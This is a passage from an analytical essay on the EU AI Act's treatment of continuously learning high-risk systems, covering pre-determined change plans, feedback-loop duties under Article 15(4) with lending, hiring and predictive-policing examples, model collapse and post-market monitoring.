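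The safe-harbour reading and the stricter reading will usually lead to the same result. Suppose a credit-scoring provider writes only that its daily updates "may alter scores". It has no safe harbour, because it described nothing in detail. It probably can't use the general exclusion either, because it never examined whether the altered scores would still comply. The two readings give different results if the provider did that work properly but recorded it somewhere other than under point 2(f). Requiring a new assessment because a good analysis is in the wrong part of the file would be hard to justify, which is another reason to prefer the safe-harbour reading.

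Schnurr also cites the exemption to support his recommendation that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications. For systems that do not learn, the exemption supports this recommendation only weakly. The legislators limited it to systems that continue learning after market placement and attached several conditions, which suggests that they did not regard frequent updating as harmless in itself.

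### Fixing the results or fixing the procedure

A provider can't list the exact weights a model will have after next year's training, because they depend on data that doesn't exist yet. If "pre-determined" required such a list, the exemption would be useless for the systems it was written for. So it must be possible to pre-determine a change without knowing every detail of it, and a provider could try to do this in two different ways.

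The plan could name the permitted results, for example that accuracy will stay above 85% and that selection rates for women and men will stay within a certain ratio. Any update within these limits would be exempt, however the provider produced it.

The plan could instead fix the procedure for updates by naming the data sources, the training method, the tests, the rule for accepting a new version and the way to restore an old one. Any update that followed this procedure would be exempt, whatever its results.

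Annex IV requires a detailed description of both the changes to the system and their effect on performance. A plan that only sets limits on performance does not describe a change to the system. It would let the provider replace a simple statistical model with a large language model, or start collecting applicants' social media posts, as long as performance stayed within those limits.

A plan that fixes only the training procedure does not satisfy Article 43(4), which also requires the provider to determine the system's performance in advance. The same procedure can produce a fair model from one year's data and an unfair one from the next. According to Schnurr, changes from online learning have to stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because going beyond them could create new risks. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds"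 that they define beforehand. The European Commission had already used that phrase in 2021.

The text therefore supports a combination, in which the procedure determines how the system may change and the limits determine how its performance may change. The "technical solutions" in point 2(f) connect them, since a test that blocks bad versions and a mechanism that restores good ones are what keep the results within the limits. (The US predetermined change control plan for medical devices combines similar elements.)

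A provider can partly assess such a plan before sale. With three years of past data, it can simulate a release two years ago, run the update procedure month by month and record how each version would have performed. If four of the 24 simulated updates would have failed and the tests caught all four, the provider has some evidence that its safeguards work. This evidence covers only the kinds of change that happened in those two years.

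The plan can also cover how new versions reach customers. Schnurr notes that the exemption affects how the law treats trials of a new version within a service already on the market. If the provider's plan said from the start that each version would first serve 5% of customers for a week, the trial would be part of the pre-determined change and not need a separate justification.

### A CV-ranking system retrained every month

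The following example is invented, including all its numbers. The Act sets no numerical limits for accuracy or for differences between groups.

A vendor sells a system that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. Each month, software retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications and recruiters' ratings, tests the new version and installs it if it passes. No employee approves individual versions, so the system continues to learn. The plan in the technical documentation fixes the type of model and the fields it may read. It also describes a held-out test, which uses cases that are never used for training.

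The test consists of 2,000 old applications, half from women and half from men. A panel of experienced recruiters has chosen the best 600, and each new version has to choose 600 as well. Accuracy is the share of the 2,000 applications on which the system and the panel agree. The ratio of selection rates is

$$R = \frac{\text{lower selection rate}}{\text{higher selection rate}},$$

so a value of 1 means that the system shortlists women and men equally often. The software installs a new version only if accuracy is at least 85% and $R$ is at least 0.80. Otherwise the previous version stays in use.

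| Version | Accuracy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | $R$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed before sale | 90% | 288 of 1,000 | 312 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Starting point |
| March | 89% | 276 of 1,000 | 324 of 1,000 | 0.85 | Installed |
| June | 92% | 258 of 1,000 | 342 of 1,000 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| September | 90% | 285 of 1,000 | 315 of 1,000 | 0.90 | Installed |

The March version is slightly worse than the original on both measures but stays within the limits. The vendor determined, described and assessed this change in advance, so the exemption covers it. The June version is the most accurate of the four, but the software rejects it because it shortlists too few women. It is never used on applicants, so the system in use does not change and does not need to be reassessed.

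The September version passes both tests with almost the same results as the original, but it gives more weight to an unbroken work history than to relevant experience. It learned this over the summer from recruiters at several large customers, who gave low ratings to people with gaps in their employment. Of the 2,000 test applicants, 100 had been out of work for more than a year because of illness. The September version shortlists 6 of them, down from 27 in the original. The vendor's test does not report results for this group, and a difference of 21 places out of 600 is hard to notice in the totals.

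Much larger shifts could go unnoticed, because up to 200 of the 600 places can go to different people while measured accuracy stays the same. At 90% accuracy, the system disagrees with the panel about 200 people. Since both choose 600, the system must have picked 100 people the panel rejected and missed 100 the panel chose. If two versions make entirely different mistakes, their shortlists share only 400 names.

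The vendor and an authority could disagree about whether the exemption covers the September update. The vendor could argue that it followed its procedure and met every limit. The authority could reply that the vendor determined only accuracy and the ratio between women and men, and never determined or assessed the effect on people who had been ill.

The authority has the better argument, but it should not take it too far. Every update changes many things that nobody measures, and if any such change removed the exemption, no learning system could use it. A sensible test, which also fits the word "affected" in the definition, is whether the update creates a new risk, or raises a known one, beyond what the provider assessed. Small unmeasured shifts would then stay exempt, but a fall from 27 to 6 for people with a history of illness would not. Such a fall may amount to disability discrimination,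 and long employment gaps are an obvious thing to check in a hiring tool.

The vendor could have written a better plan that included tests on pairs of CVs identical except for a one-year gap. These tests cover only attributes that someone thinks of in advance, so the plan could also have required a person to review any version whose shortlist differed from the original's by more than, say, 60 names. This rule would sometimes flag harmless updates, but it can catch changes that nobody predicted.

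Each update has to be compared with the assessed version. If the plan allowed 30 new names each month compared with the month before, seven updates could add up to the 200 replacements that the accuracy measure can't detect. Schnurr's proposed periodic review of small updates would address the same problem, but a provider can include the comparison in its own tests without waiting for guidance.

### When a bad version passes by chance

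The test has another weakness, because 2,000 applications are a sample. A different 2,000 would have given a somewhat different ratio for the same model. For the March version, the standard error of the logarithm of $R$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.724}{276} + \frac{0.676}{324}} \approx 0.069,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.97. The vendor measured 0.85, but the data are also compatible with a value well below its own floor. By the same calculation, a version with a true ratio of 0.75 would pass the test about one time in six.

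To be reasonably sure that the true value is above 0.80, the vendor would have to require a measured ratio of about 0.92 or use a much larger test. It should also limit the number of retries, because if the software can be retrained until some version passes, that version may have passed only by chance.

Suppose later data show that an installed version actually has a ratio of 0.75. The software followed the procedure correctly, but its performance is outside what the vendor determined, so the exemption should not protect continued use of that version. If the plan stated how often such errors would occur, how the vendor would find them and how quickly it would restore an earlier version, the vendor can argue that a short-lived mistake was part of what it had assessed. That argument fails if the vendor discovers the problem and leaves the version running for months. Restoring the earlier version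 would not need a new assessment, because the plan provides for it.

The rules on logging suggest that the legislators expected that a system could drift into a substantial modification during use. Article 12 of the Act requires that a system's logs help to detect situations that may lead to a substantial modification, as the European Commission proposed in 2021. The rule may partly be about customers who change a system themselves, but it would be odd to look for substantial modifications in the records of daily operation if a system could never drift into one.

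### Who checks the plan

The vendor of the CV-ranking system checks its own plan, because hiring tools fall under internal control. It chose 0.80 as the floor, and it also decides whether that floor is high enough and whether 2,000 test cases suffice. An authority that requests the documentation later may struggle to establish whether the plan existed at the initial assessment. The instructions for use help a little, because customers' copies should list the same pre-determined changes.

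If a notified body is involved, it examines the plan as part of the technical documentation. Point 4.7 of Annex VII also requires the provider to tell the notified body about changes after sale.

It is unclear whether this duty applies to changes the provider determined in advance. Its wording includes them, because point 4.7 covers "any change" that could affect compliance and has no exception for learning systems. On that reading, a face-recognition system that retrained itself every month would need the notified body's attention twelve times a year, even though none of the updates was a substantial modification, and a system that learned continuously could hardly operate.

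The more practical reading is that the certificate covers the system together with its plan. The notified body has then already assessed any update that stays within the plan, and the provider has to report only departures from it. A strong argument for this reading is that it gives the exemption some use for certified systems. However, it depends on the notified body having examined the plan closely enough to approve future versions that it will never see individually. The body could use its periodic audits to check whether the updates followed the plan.

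Point 4.7 also covers unintended changes, so it would apply to the September version if the system were certified. The provider would have to report the effect on people who had been ill, and someone outside the company would decide what to do about the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision itself.

A notified body can probably also approve an amendment to the plan by issuing a supplement to the certificate. It is less certain that the exemption would cover later updates under the amended plan, because Article 43(4) refers to changes the provider determined at the initial assessment. A cautious provider would ask for a full new assessment if it wanted to add a new data source or a different kind of model. Under internal control, the provider cannot ask for a supplement, so it has to either repeat its self-assessment or conclude that the amendment is not substantial.

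Point 4.7 does not cover medical devices or other products in Section A of Annex I that continue learning. The European Commission's proposal already contained this gap, so it was not a late compromise.

### The temptation to write a very broad plan

A broad plan saves the provider money later. If the CV-ranking vendor set its accuracy floor at 60% and allowed "any data relevant to recruitment", it would hardly ever have to repeat the conformity assessment. Schnurr's point about the strategic choice of scope is especially relevant here, because under internal control the vendor can set the scope without anyone else's approval.

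The high-risk requirements are the main legal limit on predetermined changes. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's lifetime, so a provider's plan can't validly allow accuracy to fall below that level. If 60% is too low for a hiring tool, the plan permits unlawful versions, and its technical solutions do not "ensure continuous compliance". The phrase about relevant data does not meet the requirement of a detailed description, because an assessor can't determine from it which data the system will use.

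A broader plan should also require more evidence. The provider has to show that the system would comply across the whole range the plan permits, not just near the version it tested. A plan that allows five new data sources and three types of model needs tests of many combinations, including some the provider may never use. This gives an honest provider a reason to keep the plan narrow, but a careless one can write a broad plan, run only the tests a narrow plan would need, and hope that no authority compares the plan with the tests.

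Customers may put some pressure on providers, because they can read in the instructions how far the system is allowed to change. A large employer might refuse a tool whose performance may lawfully fall from 90% today to 60%. Still, many buyers will care more about avoiding interruptions, and the job applicants who bear the risk do not choose the tool.

The provider also takes a legal risk. If an authority later rejects the plan, every update made under the plan loses the exemption, and several years of unassessed changes may turn out to include substantial modifications. This risk should deter large companies with a reputation to protect. How much it deters others will depend on how often authorities read technical documentation.

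A very narrow plan can also cause problems, because a vendor that permits only small changes to one model may have to choose between a new assessment and leaving a known fault in place. The best plan probably allows fairly broad routine retraining but sets strict limits on new data sources, new model types and results for groups at risk of discrimination.

### What harmonised standards can settle

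A harmonised standard could spare providers some of this guesswork. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system conforms to one whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard available so far. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for managing modifications. A provider that follows such procedures should be able to show who may approve a change to the plan, which tests took place and which version was in use on a given day. A provider whose system changes every month needs these records to show that the updates followed the plan.

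However, a quality-management standard covers how a company organises its work. It does not establish that $R \geq 0.80$ is fair or that a test with 2,000 applications is large enough. A vendor could run an exemplary approval process and still approve a badly chosen limit. Standards on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness could help with the limits themselves, but they are not yet available.

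The missing standards also affect who reads the plan for a system's future changes. Until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the high-risk requirements, a notified body must assess a learning face-recognition system that falls under Annex III. Once the standards are complete, the provider may choose to assess the system itself, and the plan might then have no outside reader before the system is sold.

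## The duty to limit feedback loops, and what simulations show about it

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, it sees repayments only from the people the model approved, and the next version of the model learns from those repayments.

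### What Article 15(4) requires

The last sentence of Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to develop their systems in a way that removes or reduces "as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also ensure that "appropriate mitigation measures" address any such feedback loops. A lender could reduce the risk by granting a few loans regardless of the model's score, and mitigate what remains by correcting the training data to account for the applicants it rejected.

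Both obligations concern how the provider develops the system, so the provider has to build the countermeasures into the product before sale. This is awkward when the deployer controls the decisions. A software firm can include a function that approves a few applicants at random, but the bank that buys the software may want to switch it off.

"As far as possible" cannot require a provider to freeze the model, even though that would always remove the loop, because the sentence is about systems that continue to learn. Still, the phrase seems demanding. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper, points out that the Act's rule on risk management uses "as far as technically feasible", which a legal commentary considers less strict. However, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*,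 note that providers may take account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and that Article 9 allows an acceptable residual risk. A provider should probably have to adopt any measure that experts know to work, unless it costs far more than the harm it would prevent.

The word "possibly" means that an authority does not have to prove that the outputs are biased. But the Act does not define bias, and Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, finds it unclear whether "bias" means the same here as in the rules on training data. He also notes that common measures of fairness can contradict each other. Suppose 90% of applicants in one group and 70% in another would repay a loan. A model that approves exactly these people makes no mistakes, but it approves the groups at different rates. If the bank instead approves 80% of each group, it has to reject some people in the first group who would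 repay and accept some in the second who would not. Either model is therefore "possibly biased" by some measure.

The Act also does not provide a way to measure how strong a feedback loop is. Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a practitioner guide from aai-institute, refers providers to ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 for evaluating robustness, but following that specification does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

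The word "input" could also be read too narrowly. If it meant only "input data" as defined in Article 3(33), the data from which a system produces an output, the duty would not cover the bank's loop, in which past decisions shape the training data. That reading would make little sense in a rule about systems that learn, and Nolte and colleagues treat biased training data collected during use as the main problem.

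The reason for concern, according to *Recital 67* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that biases in a system's results tend to "gradually increase" and so amplify existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups such as ethnic minorities. The recital mainly explains the rules on data quality and, unlike Article 15(4), is not limited to systems that continue to learn.

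### From the 2021 proposal to the final wording

In 2021 the Commission proposed only the obligation to mitigate and described the problem differently, as "possibly biased outputs due to outputs used as an input for future operations". The Council of the EU's January 2022 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, replaced "due to outputs used as" with "influencing". According to the accompanying note, the rule should also cover the "indirect effects" of feedback loops.

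This edit matters for lending and hiring. A bank's rejections determine which repayment records exist, but the bank does not feed the rejections themselves back into the model. Under the 2021 wording, a provider could therefore have argued that it never used an output "as an input". That argument fails under the final wording, because the outputs influence the input.

The January draft still had no duty to eliminate or reduce the risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) shows that the Council's position included this duty by December 2022. Without it, providers could have let a feedback loop form as long as they dealt with the results.

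### Feedback loops and data poisoning

Article 15(5) also deals with corrupted training data, but only when someone attacks the system. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. For example, a fraud ring commits data poisoning if it repays hundreds of small loans to teach a credit model that its members are safe. A feedback loop can arise without any attack, as when the model keeps rejecting self-employed borrowers and so stops receiving data on them.

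The same defence may not work against both. A filter that removes suspicious records might stop the fraud ring, but every record in the bank's loop is genuine. The filter could even make the loop worse, because the few records from a group that the bank rarely accepts will look unusual.

The required level of protection may differ too. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly higher standard for unintentional problems, since these are mostly within the provider's control. On that view, excellent security against poisoning is not enough to meet a provider's duty to limit its own feedback loops.

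### How a decision determines what the system can learn

The following bank is invented. It earns €100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €400 on one that the borrower does not, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It lends to a group of applicants only if its model estimates a repayment rate of at least 80%. (A real model would use many characteristics of each applicant, but the problem is the same.)

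Employees and self-employed people both repay 85% of the time, so the bank ought to lend to both. It has records of 500 loans to employees, of which 425 were repaid, and of only 20 to self-employed people, of which 15 were repaid. Its estimates are therefore 85% and 75%. From then on:

1. The model rejects all self-employed applicants, because 75% is below the cut-off.
2. The bank observes repayments only from the employees it lent to.
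3. It adds these repayments to the training data and updates the model.
4. The estimate for employees becomes more precise, while the estimate for the self-employed stays at 75%.

The bank will never discover the mistake, however often it updates its model. The original error arose by chance. If the true repayment rate is 85%, about one in six samples of 20 loans will contain 15 or fewer repayments.

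An overestimate would correct itself. If 19 of the 20 self-employed borrowers had repaid, the bank would have estimated a repayment rate of 95%, lent to many more of them and soon seen the rate fall towards 85%. So a system that learns only from the people it accepts tends to correct repayment estimates that are too high and keep those that are too low. This harms small groups most, because their first estimates are based on the fewest cases.

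Hiring has the same problem, since an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The ratings of candidates are often distorted too, because recruiters who have seen the system's ranking may give higher ratings to those at the top. The system then learns from outcomes it has partly caused. Deman describes this effect in search engines, where the link that people click most may simply be the one the engine put first.

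### The urn model of predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a classic urn model from probability theory to show what happens when police patrols follow past crime records. The urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, in one colour for district A and another for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district it represents. If the patrol discovers an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

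Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, $N = n_A + n_B$ their total and $p = n_A/N$ the share for district A. A patrol discovers an incident with probability $\lambda_A$ in A and $\lambda_B$ in B. The police go to A with probability $p$, so on average a day adds $p\lambda_A$ balls for A and $(1-p)\lambda_B$ for B. The expected change in A's share is

$$E[\Delta p] = \frac{p(1-p)(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)}{N+1}.$$

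If $\lambda_A$ is larger than $\lambda_B$, this is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. A's share therefore keeps growing, and in the long run almost all patrols go to A, even if crime there is only slightly more common. This happens because the difference in crime affects the records twice. District A produces more incidents per patrol, and those incidents also bring it more patrols.

The correction gives an incident less weight the more likely the police were to patrol its district. One version adds a ball for A only with probability $1-p$, and a ball for B only with probability $p$. The average additions are then $p(1-p)\lambda_A$ and $p(1-p)\lambda_B$. Since $p(1-p)$ appears in both, new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$, whatever the current allocation of patrols. A's share therefore settles at $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$.

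In this example, patrols discover an incident 30% of the time in A and 20% in B, so the correct share for A is 60%. Each district starts with 50 records, the police send out 100 patrols per round, and every round produces exactly the average number of incidents.

| Round | Patrols to A / B | Incidents in A / B | Records for A / B | A's share | A's share with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
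| Start | | | 50 / 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 15 / 10 | 65 / 60 | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 15.6 / 9.6 | 80.6 / 69.6 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 53.7 / 46.3 | 16.1 / 9.3 | 96.7 / 78.9 | 55.1% | 52.7% |

Without the correction, A's share approaches 60% faster but then keeps rising. If the police update the records after every patrol, it reaches 60% after about 700 patrols, 75% after about 6,300 and 90% after about 141,000. With the correction, it is about 59% after 6,300 patrols and never drifts far beyond 60%. A short trial before sale would therefore favour the faulty, uncorrected system.

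(A police chief who cares only about the number of discoveries might not mind sending everyone to A, which has more crime per patrol. But the records would no longer show how much crime there is in B.)

The model also qualifies the recital's claim that biases gradually increase. Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but past over-policing has given A 70% of the records. A's share of patrols will rise or fall in individual runs before settling, but its average across runs will stay at 70%, so on average the loop preserves the old bias without amplifying it. If the police always patrol the district with the most records instead of drawing a ball, A gets every patrol from the first day. The harm from a loop therefore depends heavily on the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

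### Testing the model against more realistic policing

Police also learn of crimes from residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it, and a small addition to the worked example shows why. Suppose that for every patrol, wherever it goes, residents report on average 0.06 incidents in A and 0.04 in B, which is the correct ratio of 60 to 40. A's share then settles at about 77%, which is below the 100% reached without reports but still above the correct 60%. With five times as many reports, it settles at about 65%.

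Crime reports can also be biased if people in one district trust the police less. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated predictive policing in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) and warned that feedback loops can form easily. The causes it named include low and uneven reporting rates and differences in how readily police detect crimes. A provider therefore can't assume that data from outside the loop are neutral.

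Lum and Isaac applied the PredPol algorithm to real police records from Oakland, California. In Deman's summary, they found that it would direct drug policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was similar. The algorithm did not use race as an input. This is better evidence than a simulation of an invented city, but it was still a simulation, and it doesn't show how much officers would have followed the algorithm's suggestions or how the resulting arrests would have changed the records.

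The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is weak evidence about feedback loops in particular. Deman describes a self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to detect fraud, and the scandal affected at least 35,000 parents. However, the system directly treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, which would have been a problem from the first day even without any learning.

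The urn model proves that a feedback loop can do serious damage under stated assumptions, and the simulations suggest that those assumptions are plausible. They do not establish how large the effect generally is in practice. The policing results apply only partly to the AI Act, because the law enforcement entries in Annex III mostly concern individual people. A system that only ranks neighbourhoods may therefore not be high-risk.

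### Models that learn from their own outputs

In lending, the outcomes are real, and the system only affects which of them the bank sees. A system that writes text can contaminate its training data more directly, because its output may be used to train the next version. Suppose an assistant drafts case summaries for benefits offices, and its provider retrains it on the archived summaries. After a while, most of the summaries in the archive will be ones the assistant drafted.

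Rare cases disappear first. If 1% of cases involve an unusual disability and a model generates 100 examples in the correct proportions, the chance that none of them mentions the disability is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those examples would contain no information about such cases, and neither would later models trained only on its output. With 1,000 examples, the chance of losing the disability in one generation is almost zero, but its share of the examples can still drift downwards over many generations.

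Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, tested this on a small language model. They trained each generation of the model on text generated by the previous one, and the models got worse. When they kept 10% of the original human-written data in every generation, the decline was minor.

Their design was rather extreme, because developers do not usually throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing each generation's data with adding the new outputs to everything collected so far. In a simple regression model, replacement made the error grow with every generation. Accumulation kept it below about 1.64 times its original level, however many generations followed, because each new batch made up a smaller part of the growing data set and its errors had less effect.

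Keeping the original data may prevent a collapse but still leave the assistant worse than one trained on human summaries alone. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) found that even a very small constant fraction of generated data can stop a regression model from improving as its training set grows. More data reduces random errors, but not a systematic error present in a fixed share of the examples.

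Which legal duty applies depends largely on who bears the errors. If the assistant forgets rare disabilities, its outputs are biased against disabled people and the feedback-loop duty applies. If it becomes slightly vaguer about everyone, the result is harder to call biased, and the general requirement to be resilient against errors fits better.

### What the countermeasures cost and achieve

The invented bank could escape its feedback loop by lending to some applicants at random. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply each month and the bank lends to a random 2% of them. After three months it has made 60 new loans, of which about 51 are repaid. Adding the original 20 loans gives 66 repayments out of 80, or 82.5%, which is above the cut-off.

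If the bank's pessimistic estimate had been right, each experimental loan would have lost €25 on average, or €500 a month for 20 loans. But the estimate was wrong. Each loan earns €25 on average, so lending to all 1,000 applicants would earn €25,000 a month. Random exploration is cheap here compared with the profit the bank may be missing. A provider that refuses to consider it would struggle to claim that it had reduced the risk "as far as possible".

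Exploration is less attractive elsewhere. A hospital should not withhold treatment at random to find out whether its model is right. Experimental loans also hurt borrowers who can't repay them, and consumer credit law may limit such experiments because it obliges lenders to assess whether people can afford their loans. Employers can explore more mildly by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants without hiring them. This gives weaker evidence than job performance but takes only some time.

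Reweighting, the correction in the urn model, makes better use of existing data. If the bank accepts an applicant with a probability of 2%, it can count that person's repayment 50 times to represent the others it rejected. But one unlucky default then also counts 50 times, so the estimates fluctuate more. The system must also record each probability when it makes the decision. Reweighting cannot correct for people the system never accepts, because there is no repayment to multiply. A bank with a fixed cut-off therefore needs some exploration before it can use this method.

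Reweighting is a good example of a mitigation measure. The bank's decisions still influence which data it collects, but the correction keeps them from distorting what the model learns. Reweighting alone probably would not satisfy the duty to reduce the risk in the first place, at least where cheap exploration is possible.

A provider could also use data on outcomes that do not depend on its own system. Police could use surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. A bank could find out whether applicants it rejected repaid loans from other lenders, although this would not cover people whom every lender rejected. For hiring, experienced recruiters could rate a sample of applications without seeing the ranking. Collecting such data mostly requires money and access to personal data. In the urn example, adding outside reports to the records reduced the error but left A's share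 too high. Outside data are probably more useful for checking the system than for training it. If a survey puts A's share of crime at 60% while its share in the records has climbed to 75%, the difference measures how far the loop has distorted the records. The Act does not otherwise tell providers how to measure this.

Excluding model-generated data works best for systems that write text. The provider has to label what the system wrote, which is easy for untouched drafts but hard once caseworkers have edited them. If it excludes everything doubtful, it may lose the corrections the system should learn from. Keeping a fixed stock of human-written cases in every training run is easier, and Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10% of the original data supports it. Excluding model-generated data is useless for the bank, because its repayment records all come from real people. The bank's problem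 is that some people are missing from those records.

Waiting longer before retraining often does little to limit feedback loops, so by itself it hardly counts as reducing the risk. In the urn example, updating the records after every 100 patrols instead of after each one only reduces A's share after 700 patrols from about 60% to 59%. The bank would learn nothing new about self-employed applicants if it retrained once a year instead of every day. Delay does help when outcomes take time to appear, since a loan that looks fine after two months may still default. It also gives someone a chance to examine the new data.

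Most lenders and employers could defensibly combine a small amount of exploration with reweighting and an occasional outside check. A provider that rejects exploration for good reasons, as in medicine, should have to rely more on independent data. In either case, it would help to simulate the loop before sale, with and without these measures, over many more rounds than seem necessary.

### Systems that do not learn but still shape their inputs

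A frozen model can also be part of a feedback loop. For example, a credit model whose weights never change might give a self-employed applicant a low score, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. Because of the higher rate, the applicant misses two payments. At the next application, the applicant's credit history is worse, and the model gives an even lower score. The system's output has influenced its input, but the feedback-loop sentence does not apply because the system has learned nothing.

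Meding concludes that the Act regulates discriminatory outputs only if a system continues to learn. But Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may still have to deal with loops in a frozen system under the general accuracy requirement in Article 15(1), because changing inputs can make the system less accurate. The risk-management duty in Article 9 supports their view, since it covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and has no exception for frozen models.

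But accuracy is a poor safeguard against self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose 15% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, but the model predicts 30%. The bank raises the rate to cover the expected losses, and 30% of the group then default. The model's measured accuracy is excellent even though it was wrong about how many would default at the normal rate. A test that only compares predictions with outcomes would not detect the loop. To detect it, the bank would have to offer some of these borrowers the normal rate and see how many default.

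The data rules in Article 10 fill part of the gap. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and it applies to frozen models that have been trained on data. A provider that develops a new model from the decisions of an old one must therefore consider how those decisions shaped the data. But as Deman points out, Article 10 is designed mainly to prevent bias before release. It does little about a loop that starts afterwards. People who suffer discrimination can still rely on non-discrimination law, which applies whether or not a system learns, though they first have to find out what happened.

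The duty is also difficult to apply to loops between several systems. A frozen hiring tool may influence which jobs people get, and those jobs then appear in the records from which another company's credit model learns. Because the credit model continues to learn, its provider has a duty to limit feedback loops, but the biased outputs come from someone else's product. Article 15(4) does not specify that the outputs and the future operations must belong to the same system. But a duty to control other companies' outputs would be unworkable, and the provider could at most examine the data it receives.

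The feedback-loop duty applies only to systems that continue to learn, which gives providers a questionable incentive. A model that engineers retrain and approve by hand may not count as such a system, so the provider of the bank's model could try to avoid the duty by putting an engineer in charge of each update. The engineer may catch some bad versions, but also has no repayment data from self-employed applicants.

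## Whether one assessment plus monitoring can cover a changing system

The conformity assessment of a high-risk AI system shows how the system performs at one moment. After that, the AI Act relies mainly on the provider to notice when that performance changes. The provider compares data from real use with the baseline from the assessment, such as 90% accuracy with similar results for women and men. For a system that keeps learning, this works only if the provider detects harmful changes early enough for someone to act on them.

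### What the provider must do after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, based on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The provider must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and use them to evaluate whether it still meets the high-risk requirements. Recital 155 gives systems that continue to learn as a particular reason for monitoring. Under the recital, providers should also analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with others. This analysis could reveal the problem with the hospital ward monitor whose alarms became unreliable after another company recalibrated the scores it used.

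The Act leaves most of the plan's content to the provider. The Digital Omnibus removes the binding template, a change that a Council of the EU document presents as offering more flexibility. The voluntary template is due in September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III uses begin to apply, which leaves a provider little time to agree with its customers on what data they will send.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify substantial modifications and situations that may create a risk, and they must support monitoring. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For a system that changes every month, the logs should also show which version produced each output, because otherwise nobody can trace a bad decision to an update. Article 12 does not mention this explicitly.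 Six months is also rather short, since a provider that wants to check in December whether its tool treats applicants as it did in January needs the January logs.

Even a complete log doesn't show whether an output was right. To check that, the provider needs labelled cases, for which someone has established the correct answer. A bank learns the correct answer when a loan falls due, but a hiring tool's provider may have to pay experienced recruiters to rate applications.

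If a provider has reason to think that its system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The correction can require a new conformity assessment. For example, retraining a weak model on a new kind of data may count as a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for such repairs in its initial assessment.

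Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Recital 155 lists deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights among these incidents, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. But providers would probably never report a fall in accuracy of three percentage points for older applicants, because no single rejection would reveal it.

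During an incident investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A system that retrains itself overnight could destroy evidence of those causes without anyone intending it, so its provider should store every version and be able to stop the updates.

### When a changed system is still the same system

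Comparing a system with its baseline makes sense only if it is still the system that someone assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act therefore depends on judgements about identity. He proposes a criterion from the philosophy of artefacts. An AI system remains the same over time if it keeps:

- the same function, which is what its designers built it to do;
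- the same trustworthiness profile, which is the set of requirements that define when it works properly, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- the same trustworthiness level, which is an overall grade for how well it meets those requirements.

The function roughly matches the Act's "intended purpose", and the profile roughly matches the high-risk requirements as they apply to a particular system. The Act has no overall grade.

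Ferrario applies the criterion to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the patients no longer resemble those in the development data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Clinicians then find the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

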